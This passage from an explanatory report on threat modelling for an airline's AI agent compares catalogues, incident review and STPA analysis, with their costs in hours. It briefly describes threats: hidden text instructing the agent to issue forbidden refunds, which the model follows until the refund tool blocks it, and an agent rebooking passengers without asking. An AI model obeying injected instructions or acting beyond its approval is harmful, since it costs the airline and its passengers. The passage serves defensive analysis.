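| A new tool or permission | The control structure, and every threat the team discarded | If the agent can change bookings, it could move passengers to other flights without asking |
| A new model from the host | The fixed set of tests for T7, and any estimate based on old records | A new model may answer refund questions differently |
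| A new catalogue version | The new and changed entries | ATLAS grew from 66 to 101 techniques in eight months |
| An incident in a similar system | Whether the airline's agent meets the same conditions, and whether its logs contain similar cases | Anthropic found three incidents after OpenAI disclosed its own |
| A near miss | Which safeguard worked, and whether another would have worked if it had failed | The refund tool rejects a refund that hidden text requested |

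Near misses deserve particular attention because they may be recorded only in the airline's own logs. If the refund tool blocks one forbidden refund a week, the model is regularly following bad instructions and only the tool prevents a loss.

Revisions need not start from the beginning. Checking only the 35 or so new ATLAS techniques against seven components means considering about 245 pairs instead of 707. A change in the evidence for an old threat can also matter, and Cisco plans to update its catalogue when theoretical threats materialise. Reading new incidents is also manageable. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, which would take about five hours to read at two minutes each.

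### What a small team can afford

A small team can complete a reduced version of the whole procedure in less than a week. The estimates below assume two minutes for each pairing of a catalogue entry with a component, and half an hour to read and code each incident.

| Work | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | OWASP's 20 entries: 5 hours | OWASP's entries and 101 ATLAS techniques: 28 hours |
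| Incidents | 20 cases: 10 hours | 200 cases, with two people coding each: 200 hours |
| Design | One part of the system: 10–12 hours | The whole system: about 800 hours |
| Total | About 26 hours | About 1,000 hours |

The 10–12 hours come from the image generator study, in which the lead researcher needed that long to apply STPA or FMEA to one part of the product. This figure excludes eight one-hour interviews and three 90-minute workshops. The airline's employees could save some of that time because they already know the system, but they would have to learn the method. Mylius thinks a few weeks of training would be enough for someone who already works in system safety.

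The 800-hour figure is based on a pilot at Google that Mylius describes. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, which comes to about 800 hours if part-time means half-time. Google concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it earlier. However, the pilot was about the reliability of Google's services, not AI, and it is easier to see how to prevent an incident after it has happened.

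For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and Smart (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners and found that STPA and FMEA could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

Language models may reduce the effort of hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that they could make it manageable for more teams, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive records that STPA requires. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to this kind of tool and found new hazards, such as someone altering the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors.

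There is also a good case for using one approach alone. Every hour spent on a longer list is an hour not spent on fixing something. The catalogues found eight of the airline's 11 threats, including the two most serious, for about five hours of work. If the airline had only one week in total, it would do better to start building the software check on refunds than to read 200 incident reports. The best single approach depends on the situation:

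- A catalogue suits a new system with few recorded failures, or a small team that needs a reasonable list within a day.
- Incidents suit a team that has just heard about a failure in a similar product and can search its own logs for the same problem.
- Design analysis suits an unusual system that could cause serious harm, such as the software that sets insulin doses. General catalogues may not cover its most dangerous failures, and waiting for incidents would mean waiting for patients to get hurt.

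Using only one approach is harder to justify when a system can act without approval, as the airline's agent can. A catalogue alone would have left out D1, which costs $600 a day in the example. Even a team that relies on a catalogue could ask STPA's four questions about the system's most powerful command, which might take an afternoon.
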